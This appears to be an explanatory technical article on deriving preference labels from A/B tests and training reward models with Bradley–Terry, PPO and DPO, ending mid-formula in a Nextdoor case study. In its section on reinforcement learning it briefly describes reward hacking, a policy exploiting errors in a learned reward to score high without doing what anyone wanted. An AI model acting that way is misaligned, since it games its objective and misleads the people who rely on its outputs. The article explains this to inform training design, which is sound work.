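# Training reward models on preference labels from A/B tests

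## From a randomised comparison to a trained model

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of something and compares how the two groups behave. Companies run these tests on web pages, emails and advertisements, mostly to decide which version to keep, but the results can also serve as training data. When the two versions are texts or images, engineers can record each result as "output A beat output B". With enough of these records, they can train a reward model, which scores any output, including ones no user has seen. They use the scores to pick the best of several drafts from a generator, or to train the generator further. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that developers use to make chatbots more helpful. It differs from ordinary RLHF in that the preferences come from users' behaviour rather than annotators' opinions.

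In an invented example, a public library wants its 4,000 newsletter subscribers to open an email about a used-book sale. A simple rule produces subject line A, "Library book sale this Saturday". A language model writes subject line B, "Two thousand used books need a new shelf". The rule and the language model are both generation strategies, meaning fixed ways of producing an output. The mailing software sends A to 2,000 subscribers drawn at random and B to the other 2,000. Each version, together with the users who receive it, forms one arm of the test. By Monday, 58 people have clicked on A and 68 on B. The click-through rate (CTR), clicks divided by the number of times an item was shown, is 2.9% for A and 3.4% for B. The library records one preference pair for this email, with B as the winner and A as the loser.

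A model learns almost nothing from one pair, and a library that sends one email a week would need decades to collect enough pairs to be useful. A platform that sends thousands of different emails a day can collect them quickly. It trains a reward model on these pairs, and the model may learn, for example, that concrete details do better than bare announcements. The platform can then have a language model draft ten subject lines for the next email and send the one with the highest score, or it can retrain the language model to produce high-scoring lines more often. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes a very similar system that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor built for its own emails.

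### What random assignment buys

The library can credit extra clicks to the wording only because it drew the two groups at random. If it had sent A to long-standing subscribers and B to recent ones, B might have had a higher CTR just because new subscribers open more email. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give a real example of this problem from Microsoft Office 365. Users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also stay longer.

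A random draw breaks such links by giving both arms roughly the same mix of ages, habits and tastes. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) points out that the balance extends to characteristics nobody has observed. If both versions also run over the same period, holidays and news events affect the arms alike, which leaves only the text and chance to explain a difference in CTR.

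Random assignment can fail. The same paper describes an algorithm that split users in the wrong proportions and let a user's group in one experiment predict their group in another. Engineers found the fault by running an A/A test, which is an A/B test in which both groups get the same version. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running A/A tests regularly. At the 95% confidence level, about 5% of them should show a "significant" difference, and a much higher share suggests that the system is broken.

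Even perfect randomisation only measures the effect of the text as a whole. If B differs from A in length, tone and content, a single label doesn't show which difference led to more clicks. Separating these effects requires training the reward model on many pairs that differ in different ways. If one strategy nearly always writes longer lines than the other, the effect of length will be hard to separate from that of everything else about its style.

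### How the label differs from an annotator's

In ordinary RLHF, one person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses between them, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the detailed instructions annotators receive and notes that developers usually reduce the scale to a win or loss before training. An annotator can weigh several things at once, such as accuracy against tone.

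Each of the library's subscribers received only one of the two subject lines, and about 97 in 100 did not click. The label therefore comes from comparing two group averages, not from any subscriber's choice between the lines. Let *b* be the share of subscribers who would click on B but not on A, and *a* the share who would click on A but not on B. Everyone else would behave the same way with either line, so the true difference in CTR is *b* − *a*. A gap of 0.3 percentage points could come from 0.3% of subscribers who would click only on B, with none who would click only on A. The same gap, and so the same label, could also come from 3.3% who would click only on B and 3.0% who would click only on A, in which case the subscribers with a preference split almost evenly.

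Pooling can hide disagreement among annotators too, but an analyst can at least look for it in their separate judgments. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes a small 1952 example in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. One judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, the other in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons and looked much alike. The disagreement was visible only in the separate records. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object more generally to reducing many people's desires to a single reward function. An A/B test does part of that reduction before training starts, because each label already combines many people's responses. The library could still compare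 CTRs between groups such as parents and pensioners, but it could never compare one reader's reactions to both versions.

The label also depends on the chosen metric. Kohavi and Longbotham urge organisations to settle on one overall criterion and warn that short-term measures easily mislead. For example, a search engine that gets worse can gain queries for a while because people have to search again. The library counts clicks, so a subject line that promises something the email does not contain may well win, although an annotator who saw both subject lines and the email could have marked it down. However, the A/B label comes from the actual audience's ordinary behaviour, which for some purposes is worth more than an outsider's opinion of what the audience would like.

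### The reward model

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write *x* for the input (here the email), *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two outputs (the subject lines) and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

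Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste and smell testing, where people judge more reliably when given only a few samples at a time. In the original notation, each item has a positive "worth", and its chance of beating another item is its worth divided by the sum of both items' worths. The score *r* is the logarithm of that worth. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with a 1929 version for chess tournaments.

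Researchers applied the idea to reward models for modern neural networks much later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them, usually in three to five seconds. A neural network learned a reward from these choices while the robot or game player trained to maximise it. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a hand-written reward.

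For text, the developer typically takes a pretrained language model and replaces its output layer with one that yields a single number. Training adjusts the parameters φ of this network to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. With *y*_w for the winner and *y*_l for the loser of each pair in the data set *D*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss as

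$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the network scores the library's winning line 0.4 and the losing line 0.1, it gives the recorded result a probability of 57%, and the pair adds 0.55 to the loss. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 43% and the pair would add 0.85. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and it adjusts them more when the network had the order wrong.

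The loss depends only on score differences. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the fit as a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features and conclude that pairwise data can determine only relative rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every subject line for the book-sale email would not change the loss. A score of 2.1 therefore does not translate into a CTR, and the library cannot use it to tell whether the book sale will draw more clicks than next week's reading hour.

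The method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives the same probability formula for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model. Training made only one pass through the preference data, because longer training gave worse results.

### Three ways to use the reward

The generator under training is called the policy, written π, and the copy of it from before training is the reference model, π_ref. Best-of-N leaves both alone. The reference model writes *N* outputs for the same input, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

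$$y=y_{k^*},\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,N\}} r(x,y_k).$$

The gains from extra drafts diminish quickly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chosen output beats a single fresh output from the reference model at most *N*/(*N*+1) of the time, which is 80% for four drafts and 94% for sixteen. This is because the fresh output is one of *N*+1 draws from the same source, so it has at least a 1/(*N*+1) chance of scoring highest. These win rates are based on the reward model's scores, and real users may disagree with them. Best-of-N also requires generating *N* drafts for every output, for as long as the system runs.

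Reinforcement learning pays that cost once, during training. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to end in reward hacking, where the policy raises the learned reward by exploiting its errors without producing what anyone wanted. A reward model that has only seen ordinary library subject lines has no sound basis for scoring "FINAL NOTICE: your account". If it happens to score such a line too high, training will drive the policy towards it. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

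$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the term is there to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

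The constant β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift, and its effect is easy to see because the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two subject lines that the reference model finds equally likely and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1 the trained policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.2 the ratio is about 148. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, since it sums over every possible text, so developers approach the solution step by step with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

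Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and solve it for the reward, which gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*). The awkward term *Z*(*x*) is the same for both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with θ for its parameters:

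$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step makes the winning text more likely and the losing text less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

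A/B data don't quite fit DPO, whose derivation assumes that the reference model wrote both texts. In the library's test, a fixed rule wrote one of them, and in other tests a human copywriter might have. When the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a reference model to imitate the winning texts, which reduces the mismatch.

### How often the label points the wrong way

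All of this takes the labels as given, but the library's label was based on 68 clicks against 58, and chance could easily have reversed it. That risk depends on the two true CTRs, *p*₁ and *p*₂, which are the rates the library would find if it could send each line to an unlimited number of similar subscribers.

With *n* views in an arm, and each view an independent chance *p* of a click, the number of clicks follows a binomial distribution, and the observed CTR has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The arms contain different people, so the variances add. The standard error (SE) of the difference between the two observed CTRs is

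$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

For large arms the observed difference is close to normally distributed around the true one. If the higher observed CTR always wins, the label is wrong whenever the observed difference falls on the other side of zero, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{wrong label})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{\mathrm{SE}}\right),$$

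where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The approximation counts an exact tie as half an error.) When the two texts are equally good the formula gives 50%. An A/A test run under this rule would still name a winner nearly every time, by what amounts to a coin toss.

Suppose the true CTRs are 3.0% for A and 3.3% for B, so B is better by a tenth. With 2,000 views per arm, the library should expect 60 clicks for A and 66 for B, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 11 clicks. The expected lead of six clicks is only about half a standard deviation, so 29% of such labels would be wrong.

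| Views per arm | SE, in percentage points | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.10 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 4% |
| 53,000 | 0.11 | 0.3% |

The last row corresponds to the usual planning standard for A/B tests. An experimenter chooses *n* so that a real difference of the expected size has an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of reaching statistical significance at the 5% level. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) sets out a formula for two proportions, which gives about 53,200 views per arm for 3.0% against 3.3%. This standard is much stricter than getting the direction right. The same 106,400 views across both arms would be enough for 26 separate comparisons at 2,000 views per arm, with seven or eight wrong labels among them if every pair had this gap. Whether one near-certain label is more useful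 than 26 doubtful ones depends on how label noise, the errors that chance puts into the labels, affects the fitted reward. Some labelling rules require significance before a winner is recorded.

The calculation treats every view as independent, which is reasonable when each subscriber gets one email. When the same person sees a version many times, the views are correlated and carry less information than independent views would, so the calculation underestimates how many are needed. Zhou and colleagues simulated a test with about five visits per user. The standard formula gave 1,472 visits per arm, and a formula that accounts for the correlation gave 2,246. In one of their real tests, the correction lengthened the experiment from one week to four.

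Small services are likely to detect only large differences. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, simulated tests on a research platform that emails personalised news, where most newsletters get no clicks. They found that 300 to 400 users per arm would suffice if the better version multiplied the odds of any click by 1.5, and 750 to 800 if it multiplied them by 1.3. Both effects are larger than the one in the library's example, where the factor is 1.1.

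## Labels from significance tests: a 2023 proposal from Fudan University and Tencent

The library named B the winner on a lead of ten clicks, which could easily have been luck. A stricter rule withholds the label until the lead is statistically significant. Han, Wei and colleagues, from Fudan University in Shanghai and the internet company Tencent, proposed such a rule for training text generators in *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023). They wanted to replace paid annotators with measurements that companies already collect, such as revenue or retention (the share of users who come back after a given time). They compared group averages because one user's decision to return or buy depends on too many personal circumstances.

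### The labelling rule

The proposal's main example is a computer-controlled character that chats with the players of a text-based game. Two random groups of players have the same conversation except for one round, in which the character gives each group a different reply. This works if the other rounds are scripted. In open conversation, players respond differently to the two replies, so the later rounds also differ, which makes it harder to assign credit to individual replies in a long conversation.

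Before the test, the experimenter chooses a group size *M*, a minimum gap δ₀, a significance level α and a type II error rate β, which is one minus the power. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Draw two groups of *M* users, show each group its version and remove invalid records. This leaves *M*₁ and *M*₂ users.
2. Run a t-test on the two averages. If the difference is not significant at level α, label the pair "equal" and stop.
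3. Otherwise, let δ be the observed gap or δ₀, whichever is larger, and compute how many users a test needs to detect a gap of δ with power 1 − β.
4. If both groups are large enough, name a winner. If not, return "no result", or draw larger groups and go back to step 1.

The t-statistic in step 2 divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar X_1-\bar X_2}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2=\Big(\frac{1}{M_1}+\frac{1}{M_2}\Big)\,\frac{f_1S_1^2+f_2S_2^2}{f_1+f_2}.$$

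Here *X̄* and *S* are a group's average and standard deviation, and *f* is its number of users minus one. (The printed formulas repeat *M*₁ and *S*₁ where the second group's values belong.) With large groups and α = 0.05, a difference is significant when *t* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The library's 68 clicks against 58 give a *t* of 0.9, so the pair is a tie under this rule.

Step 3 uses one of two standard formulas. For averages such as revenue per user, the first group needs

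$$n_1=\Big(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big(\sigma_1^2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{k}\Big)$$

users, and for rates such as CTR it needs

$$n_1=\frac{\Big[z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\bar p\,\bar q\,(1+1/k)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1q_1+p_2q_2/k}\Big]^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The second group needs *k* times as many, where *k* = *M*₂/*M*₁. The σs are standard deviations, the *p*s are the two rates, *p̄* is the pooled rate and each *q* is 1 − *p*. The *z*s are quantiles of the normal distribution, which are 1.96 and 0.84 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

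Step 4 contains a slip. The first version wins if δ is positive and the second wins if δ is negative, but δ is the larger of two positive numbers, so it is never negative. A program that followed the text literally would always pick the first version. The sign of the difference between the averages should determine the winner instead. The paper is also inconsistent about groups that are too small. The algorithm returns "no result", but according to the accompanying text, the experimenter may conclude that there is no significant difference.

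### The cost of one label

Han and colleagues used α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and a minimum gap of 1%. They did not specify whether the gap is one percentage point or a relative change of 1%, which greatly affects the number of users needed. If the CTR is 3%, detecting a gap of one percentage point means distinguishing 3% from 4%, and the formula gives about 5,300 users per group. Detecting a relative change of 1% means distinguishing 3.00% from 3.03%, which takes about 5.1 million users per group.

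At these sizes, 10,000 comparisons would need 106 million users under the first reading and 102 billion under the second, counting a person once for each test they take part in. A large platform could reach the first number, but each test would then reliably detect a better version only if it raised clicks by at least a third, and many useful rewordings presumably raise them by less.

### What the sample-size check adds

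The check in steps 3 and 4 looks like a second safeguard, but it mostly repeats the t-test. Take two groups of equal size *M* and suppose the observed gap *d* is larger than δ₀, so that δ = |*d*|. The first sample-size formula then turns the requirement *M* ≥ *n*₁ into

$$M\ge\frac{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/M}}\ge 2.80.$$

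The left side of the second inequality is the absolute value of the t-statistic, so the check only raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.80, which lowers the p-value cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.005. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that power computed from the observed effect is always a one-to-one function of the p-value and so adds no information.

If the observed gap is smaller than δ₀, the check compares the group size with the number needed to detect δ₀. Together, the two cases mean that groups too small to detect δ₀ reliably need *p* below about 0.005 for a winner, while larger groups need only *p* below 0.05. The table applies this rule with δ₀ set to one percentage point.

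| Users per group | True CTRs | "Equal" | "No result" | A winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0% and 3.0% | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 3.0% and 3.3% | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 3.0% and 4.0% | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% and 3.0% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% and 3.3% | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% and 4.0% | 3% | 0% | 97% |

Oddly, larger groups produce ten times as many false winners when the versions are equally good. With a million users per group, a version could win with an observed gap of 0.05 percentage points, so δ₀ is not really a minimum.

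The rule keeps wrong winners rare. With 2,000 users per group and true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, about 3% of its winners are actually the worse version, compared with 29% if the version with the higher observed CTR always wins. But it produces a winner in only about one in 80 comparisons. Whether such strict filters work better than other labelling rules depends on how label errors affect training.

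Another drawback of using the observed gap is that significant gaps from small tests are usually too large. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, point out that when a test has less than 50% power, a significant result must exaggerate the true effect. They examined a published claim that rounding the corners of square buttons raised CTR by 55%, but high-powered tests suggested little or no effect. In the example with 2,000 users per group, a winner needs an observed lead of about 1.5 percentage points, five times the true gap of 0.3. A label that records only the direction of the difference discards this exaggeration, but the sample-size formula uses the exaggerated gap and so returns a group size far too small for the real difference.

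Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, describe a real test of two landing pages with 157 visitors. Three of 82 visitors to one page converted (did what the site wanted), against 12 of 75 on the other. The published analysis reported a 337% improvement and an "observed power" of 97%. Kohavi and his coauthors estimate that the test's power before it started was about 3%, and that the risk of the result being false was 63%, even if a third of such ideas really work. Under the sample-size check, neither page would have been declared the winner, but about a dozen more visitors to each page at the same conversion rates would have been enough to pass it.

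### Ties and "no result"

Most labels under this rule will be ties, and most of those ties will not be evidence that the two versions are equally good. In the table, 92% of comparisons between 3.0% and 3.3% come out "equal" with 2,000 users per group. Hoenig and Heisey recommend a different test for equality. The experimenter picks a margin and declares two versions equivalent at the 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. For the library, the interval runs from −0.4 to +1.4 percentage points. With a margin of one point either way, the versions are not shown to be equivalent, so the accurate label is "no result". If both true CTRs were 3%, the library would need about 5,000 subscribers per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

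The distinction matters because a tie goes into the reward model's training data. Han and colleagues took their loss from Christiano and colleagues, whose version is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)\in D}\Big[\mu(1)\log\hat P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+\mu(2)\log\hat P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1)\Big].$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two outputs and *P̂* is the Bradley–Terry probability. The weight μ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or one half for each in a tie. A tie therefore adds least to the loss when the two scores are equal. The 2023 paper uses the same symbol, κ, for the weight in both terms. If κ were a single number, the loss would be lowest when every pair had equal scores, and the model would learn nothing. The definition that follows makes clear that κ stands for Christiano's weights.

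The loss has no term for "no result", so the natural choice is to leave those pairs out, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips that people could not compare. They also said that ties are informative if they are not too common, but under a significance test with small groups, the great majority of pairs are ties.

Too many ties shrink the learned differences between scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out by how much, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. With Δ*r* for the difference in true scores,

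$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(\Delta r-\log\theta),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-\Delta r-\log\theta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger θ means more ties, and θ = 1 gives back the ordinary model. If an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to data in which ties count as half a win each, it learns the difference

$$\Delta\hat r=\Delta r+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta r}},$$

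which is always closer to zero than the true one. When judges call a third of equally good pairs ties, θ is 2 and a true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.90. A test at the 5% level calls 95% of equally good pairs ties. If the Rao–Kupper model held for such labels, θ would be 39 and the same difference would shrink to 0.11. With β = 1 in the training objective, where β is now the penalty for leaving the reference model, the policy would write the better of two equally likely texts 1.1 times as often as the other instead of 2.7 times. Lowering the penalty would only partly correct this, because small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones.

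A developer can avoid the shrinkage by including ties as a possible outcome in the model. In experiments by Liu, Ge and Zhu, this produced better fine-tuned models than the ordinary approach, though the tie labels came from language models rather than people. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) makes the same change to DPO. Neither method distinguishes a real tie from a test that was too small to detect a difference, so the labels still need to record which is which.

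### Adding users until a winner appears

Step 4 lets the experimenter enlarge the groups and test again, which raises the share of false winners. As the procedure is printed, this increase is limited, because a non-significant result ends the comparison as "equal" and only significant results lead to adding more users. If the two versions are equally good, at most 5% of comparisons pass the first test, so the share of false winners cannot exceed 5% however often the later steps repeat. If the experimenter doubles the groups once, keeps the earlier data and so reaches the size needed for δ₀, the share grows from 0.5% to about 1.9%.

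An engineer short of training data will be tempted to extend the "equal" comparisons too, but the 5% limit on false positives then no longer holds. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) found that checking continuously and stopping at the first significant result can more than double the false-positive rate by 10,000 observations. If the test can run indefinitely, the rate reaches 100%, so an engineer who kept adding users until every pair had a winner would pick one even when the two texts were identical.

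Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. Johari and colleagues used one that measures how much better a range of possible differences fits the data than no difference does. The experimenter names a winner once this likelihood ratio passes 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. When there is no difference, the chance that the ratio ever passes 20 is at most 5%, however often the experimenter checks. For click rates, the method relies on a large-sample approximation. A commercial testing platform adopted it in January 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related service at Adobe.

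Because of this protection, Johari's test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed test designed for exactly the right effect. It was usually quicker when the fixed test's planned effect was off by 30% to 50%, which is common in practice. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Them Peek* that always-valid tests are too cautious for companies with a deadline, because the tests reserve part of the permitted error for checks that will never take place. Their method at Meta schedules the checks in advance and stops a test when its final result is sufficiently predictable. On about 2,000 real experiments, it cut the average duration from 14 days to 8, with a target false-positive rate of 10%. The method only works if people follow it, because a test that continues after it should have been abandoned has another opportunity to produce a winner by chance.

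The closest match to what Han and colleagues wanted is a test in use at the software company Atlassian. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, have the experimenter set a minimum gap and both error rates beforehand, and each check ends in "effect", "no effect" or "continue". For a test in one direction, the score is

$$C=z\psi-\tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2,$$

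where *z* is the observed difference divided by its standard error and ψ is the minimum gap divided by the same standard error. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the test stops for an effect at 2.77 and for no effect at −1.56. The library's observed gap of 0.5 points is exactly half of a one-point minimum, so its score is almost exactly zero. The data fit "no difference" and "a difference of one point" equally well, and the library should continue where the 2023 rule would have recorded a tie.

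In Atlassian's experiments, the median reduction in users compared with fixed-size tests was 45.5%, and more than three quarters of decisions were for "no effect". After such an early stop, a platform collecting labels could move users to more promising pairs. Ho and Thomas also set a maximum size, at which an undecided test defaults to "no effect", but training data should record those comparisons as "no result". The error rates are approximate, and some types of metric need separate calibration.

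### Ranking many options

Han and colleagues extended the method to *N* outputs for the same prompt, an A/B/n test that they call AN testing. Each output gets its own group of users, and the experimenter tests every pair of groups. Ten outputs make 45 pairs and, at 5,300 users per group, require 53,000 users for a single prompt. If all ten were equally good, the 45 t-tests would still produce about two significant differences on average. The tests also share groups, so if the users in one group happen to click unusually often, their output can beat several others at once.

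The paper includes no correction for this. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of tests and would require *p* below 0.0011 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Johari and colleagues proved that Bonferroni's correction and the general form of Benjamini–Hochberg both work with their always-valid p-values.

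Pairwise significance tests may not produce a complete ranking. Suppose three drafts get observed CTRs of 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.8% with 5,300 users each. The third does significantly better than the first, but the second doesn't differ significantly from either. To get a complete ranking, Han and colleagues use the Elo system from chess, in which a winner takes rating points from the loser, and more if the loser was rated higher. They then train the reward model on the ranking with a pairwise loss. Using a complete ranking brings back the weak labels that the significance tests were supposed to remove, because it puts the second draft above the first even though the test found no significant difference.

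Elo is also a poor fit because it processes matches one at a time. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) shows that the ratings depend on the order of the matches and on the settings, and the 45 comparisons from one experiment have no natural order, unlike chess games. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all of them together removes the dependence on order. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes ways to include ties, either as half-wins or as a separate outcome. If the engineers only need a ranking, they can sort the drafts by their existing CTRs.

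### Metrics that arrive late

Clicks can be measured within minutes, but 30-day retention takes a month, and a customer's lifetime value (the total they will ever spend) isn't known until they stop being a customer. Han and colleagues propose an extension for metrics with such different delays, called ANT testing, which trains a separate reward model for each metric. In the gradual version, engineers update the policy each time a metric comes in. This is simple, but Han and colleagues concede that training on one part of the goal at a time may not produce the best overall result.

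The one-time version combines the rewards *r*ₖ from all the metrics first:

$$r_{\text{target}}=\mathcal{F}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(r_k)\Big),$$

where the *w*ₖ are weights and 𝓕 and the *f*ₖ are functions that the designer chooses or a network learns. A very large weight on one metric makes it the only goal. The method has to predict any metric that has not yet arrived, which adds error, and choosing the weights takes expert knowledge.

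The weights are also hard to interpret, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common unit and noisier labels produce smaller score differences. Retention is probably a noisier measure of a single message than clicks are, so equal weights would favour clicks even if the company valued both equally.

Delayed metrics also complicate the tests. Ho and Thomas give every user the same observation window and count each user only when it closes. With a 30-day window, someone who joins on day 14 enters the results on day 44. This prevents early checks from mixing users observed for a month with users observed for a day. But one changed reply is still unlikely to move retention much. If 40% of players normally return after a month, detecting a rise to 40.1% takes about 3.8 million players per group.

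### The experiment

Han and colleagues tried the method on a model that writes product comments, training it with PPO to get more shoppers to click through to the product page. The paper's training curve shows that scores from an emotion-rating network became steadier over time. These scores measure a comment's tone, not whether it attracts clicks. A second demonstration covers only the step of drawing larger groups and testing again.

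The paper states that training improved CTR over the original model but gives no figure for the gain. It also doesn't report the CTR before training, the number of users or how many comparisons produced a winner.

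## Email subject lines at Nextdoor

In December 2023, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor published *Let AI Entertain You*, which gives fuller results than Han and colleagues did. It covers the accuracy of the reward models, the effect on users and the labelling rule, which was much looser than Han and colleagues' rule.

Nextdoor emails its users about posts from their neighbourhood. Its existing method used a fixed rule to extract each subject line from the post. Nextdoor tested this method against subject lines written by ChatGPT. For each post, one random group of users received the rule-based line and another received ChatGPT's.

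In an invented example, a post begins "Hi everyone, hope you had a good weekend" and then reports a grey cat on a porch on Elm Street. A rule that uses the opening words as the subject line produces a dull one, and ChatGPT could easily write a better one, such as "Grey cat found on Elm Street". If the post had begun "Whose cat is this?", ChatGPT would have struggled to improve on the rule's subject line.

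### The labelling rule

Nextdoor picked the winner from the ratio of the two CTRs. With ρ for ChatGPT's CTR divided by the rule's, the label is

$$\text{winner}=\begin{cases}\text{ChatGPT} & \text{if } \rho>1.10,\\ \text{rule} & \text{if } \rho<0.90,\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The team dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends, which left about 50,000 examples. ChatGPT's line won 40% of them. To win, ChatGPT's line had to have a CTR 10% above the rule's, and the rule's line had to have one 11% above ChatGPT's, but this difference is far too small to affect the result. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), a later paper by the same team, describes the winner simply as the line with the higher CTR.

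Posts averaged about 600 sends, so if each example is one post, the data set represents roughly 30 million emails. Han and colleagues' settings can require 5,300 users per group, and at that size the same emails would have been enough for only about 2,800 comparisons.

Nextdoor got so many labels by accepting weak evidence. A 10% margin looks like protection against chance, but it takes no account of how uncertain the ratio is. For reasonably large groups, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

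$$\mathrm{SE}(\log\rho)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}},$$

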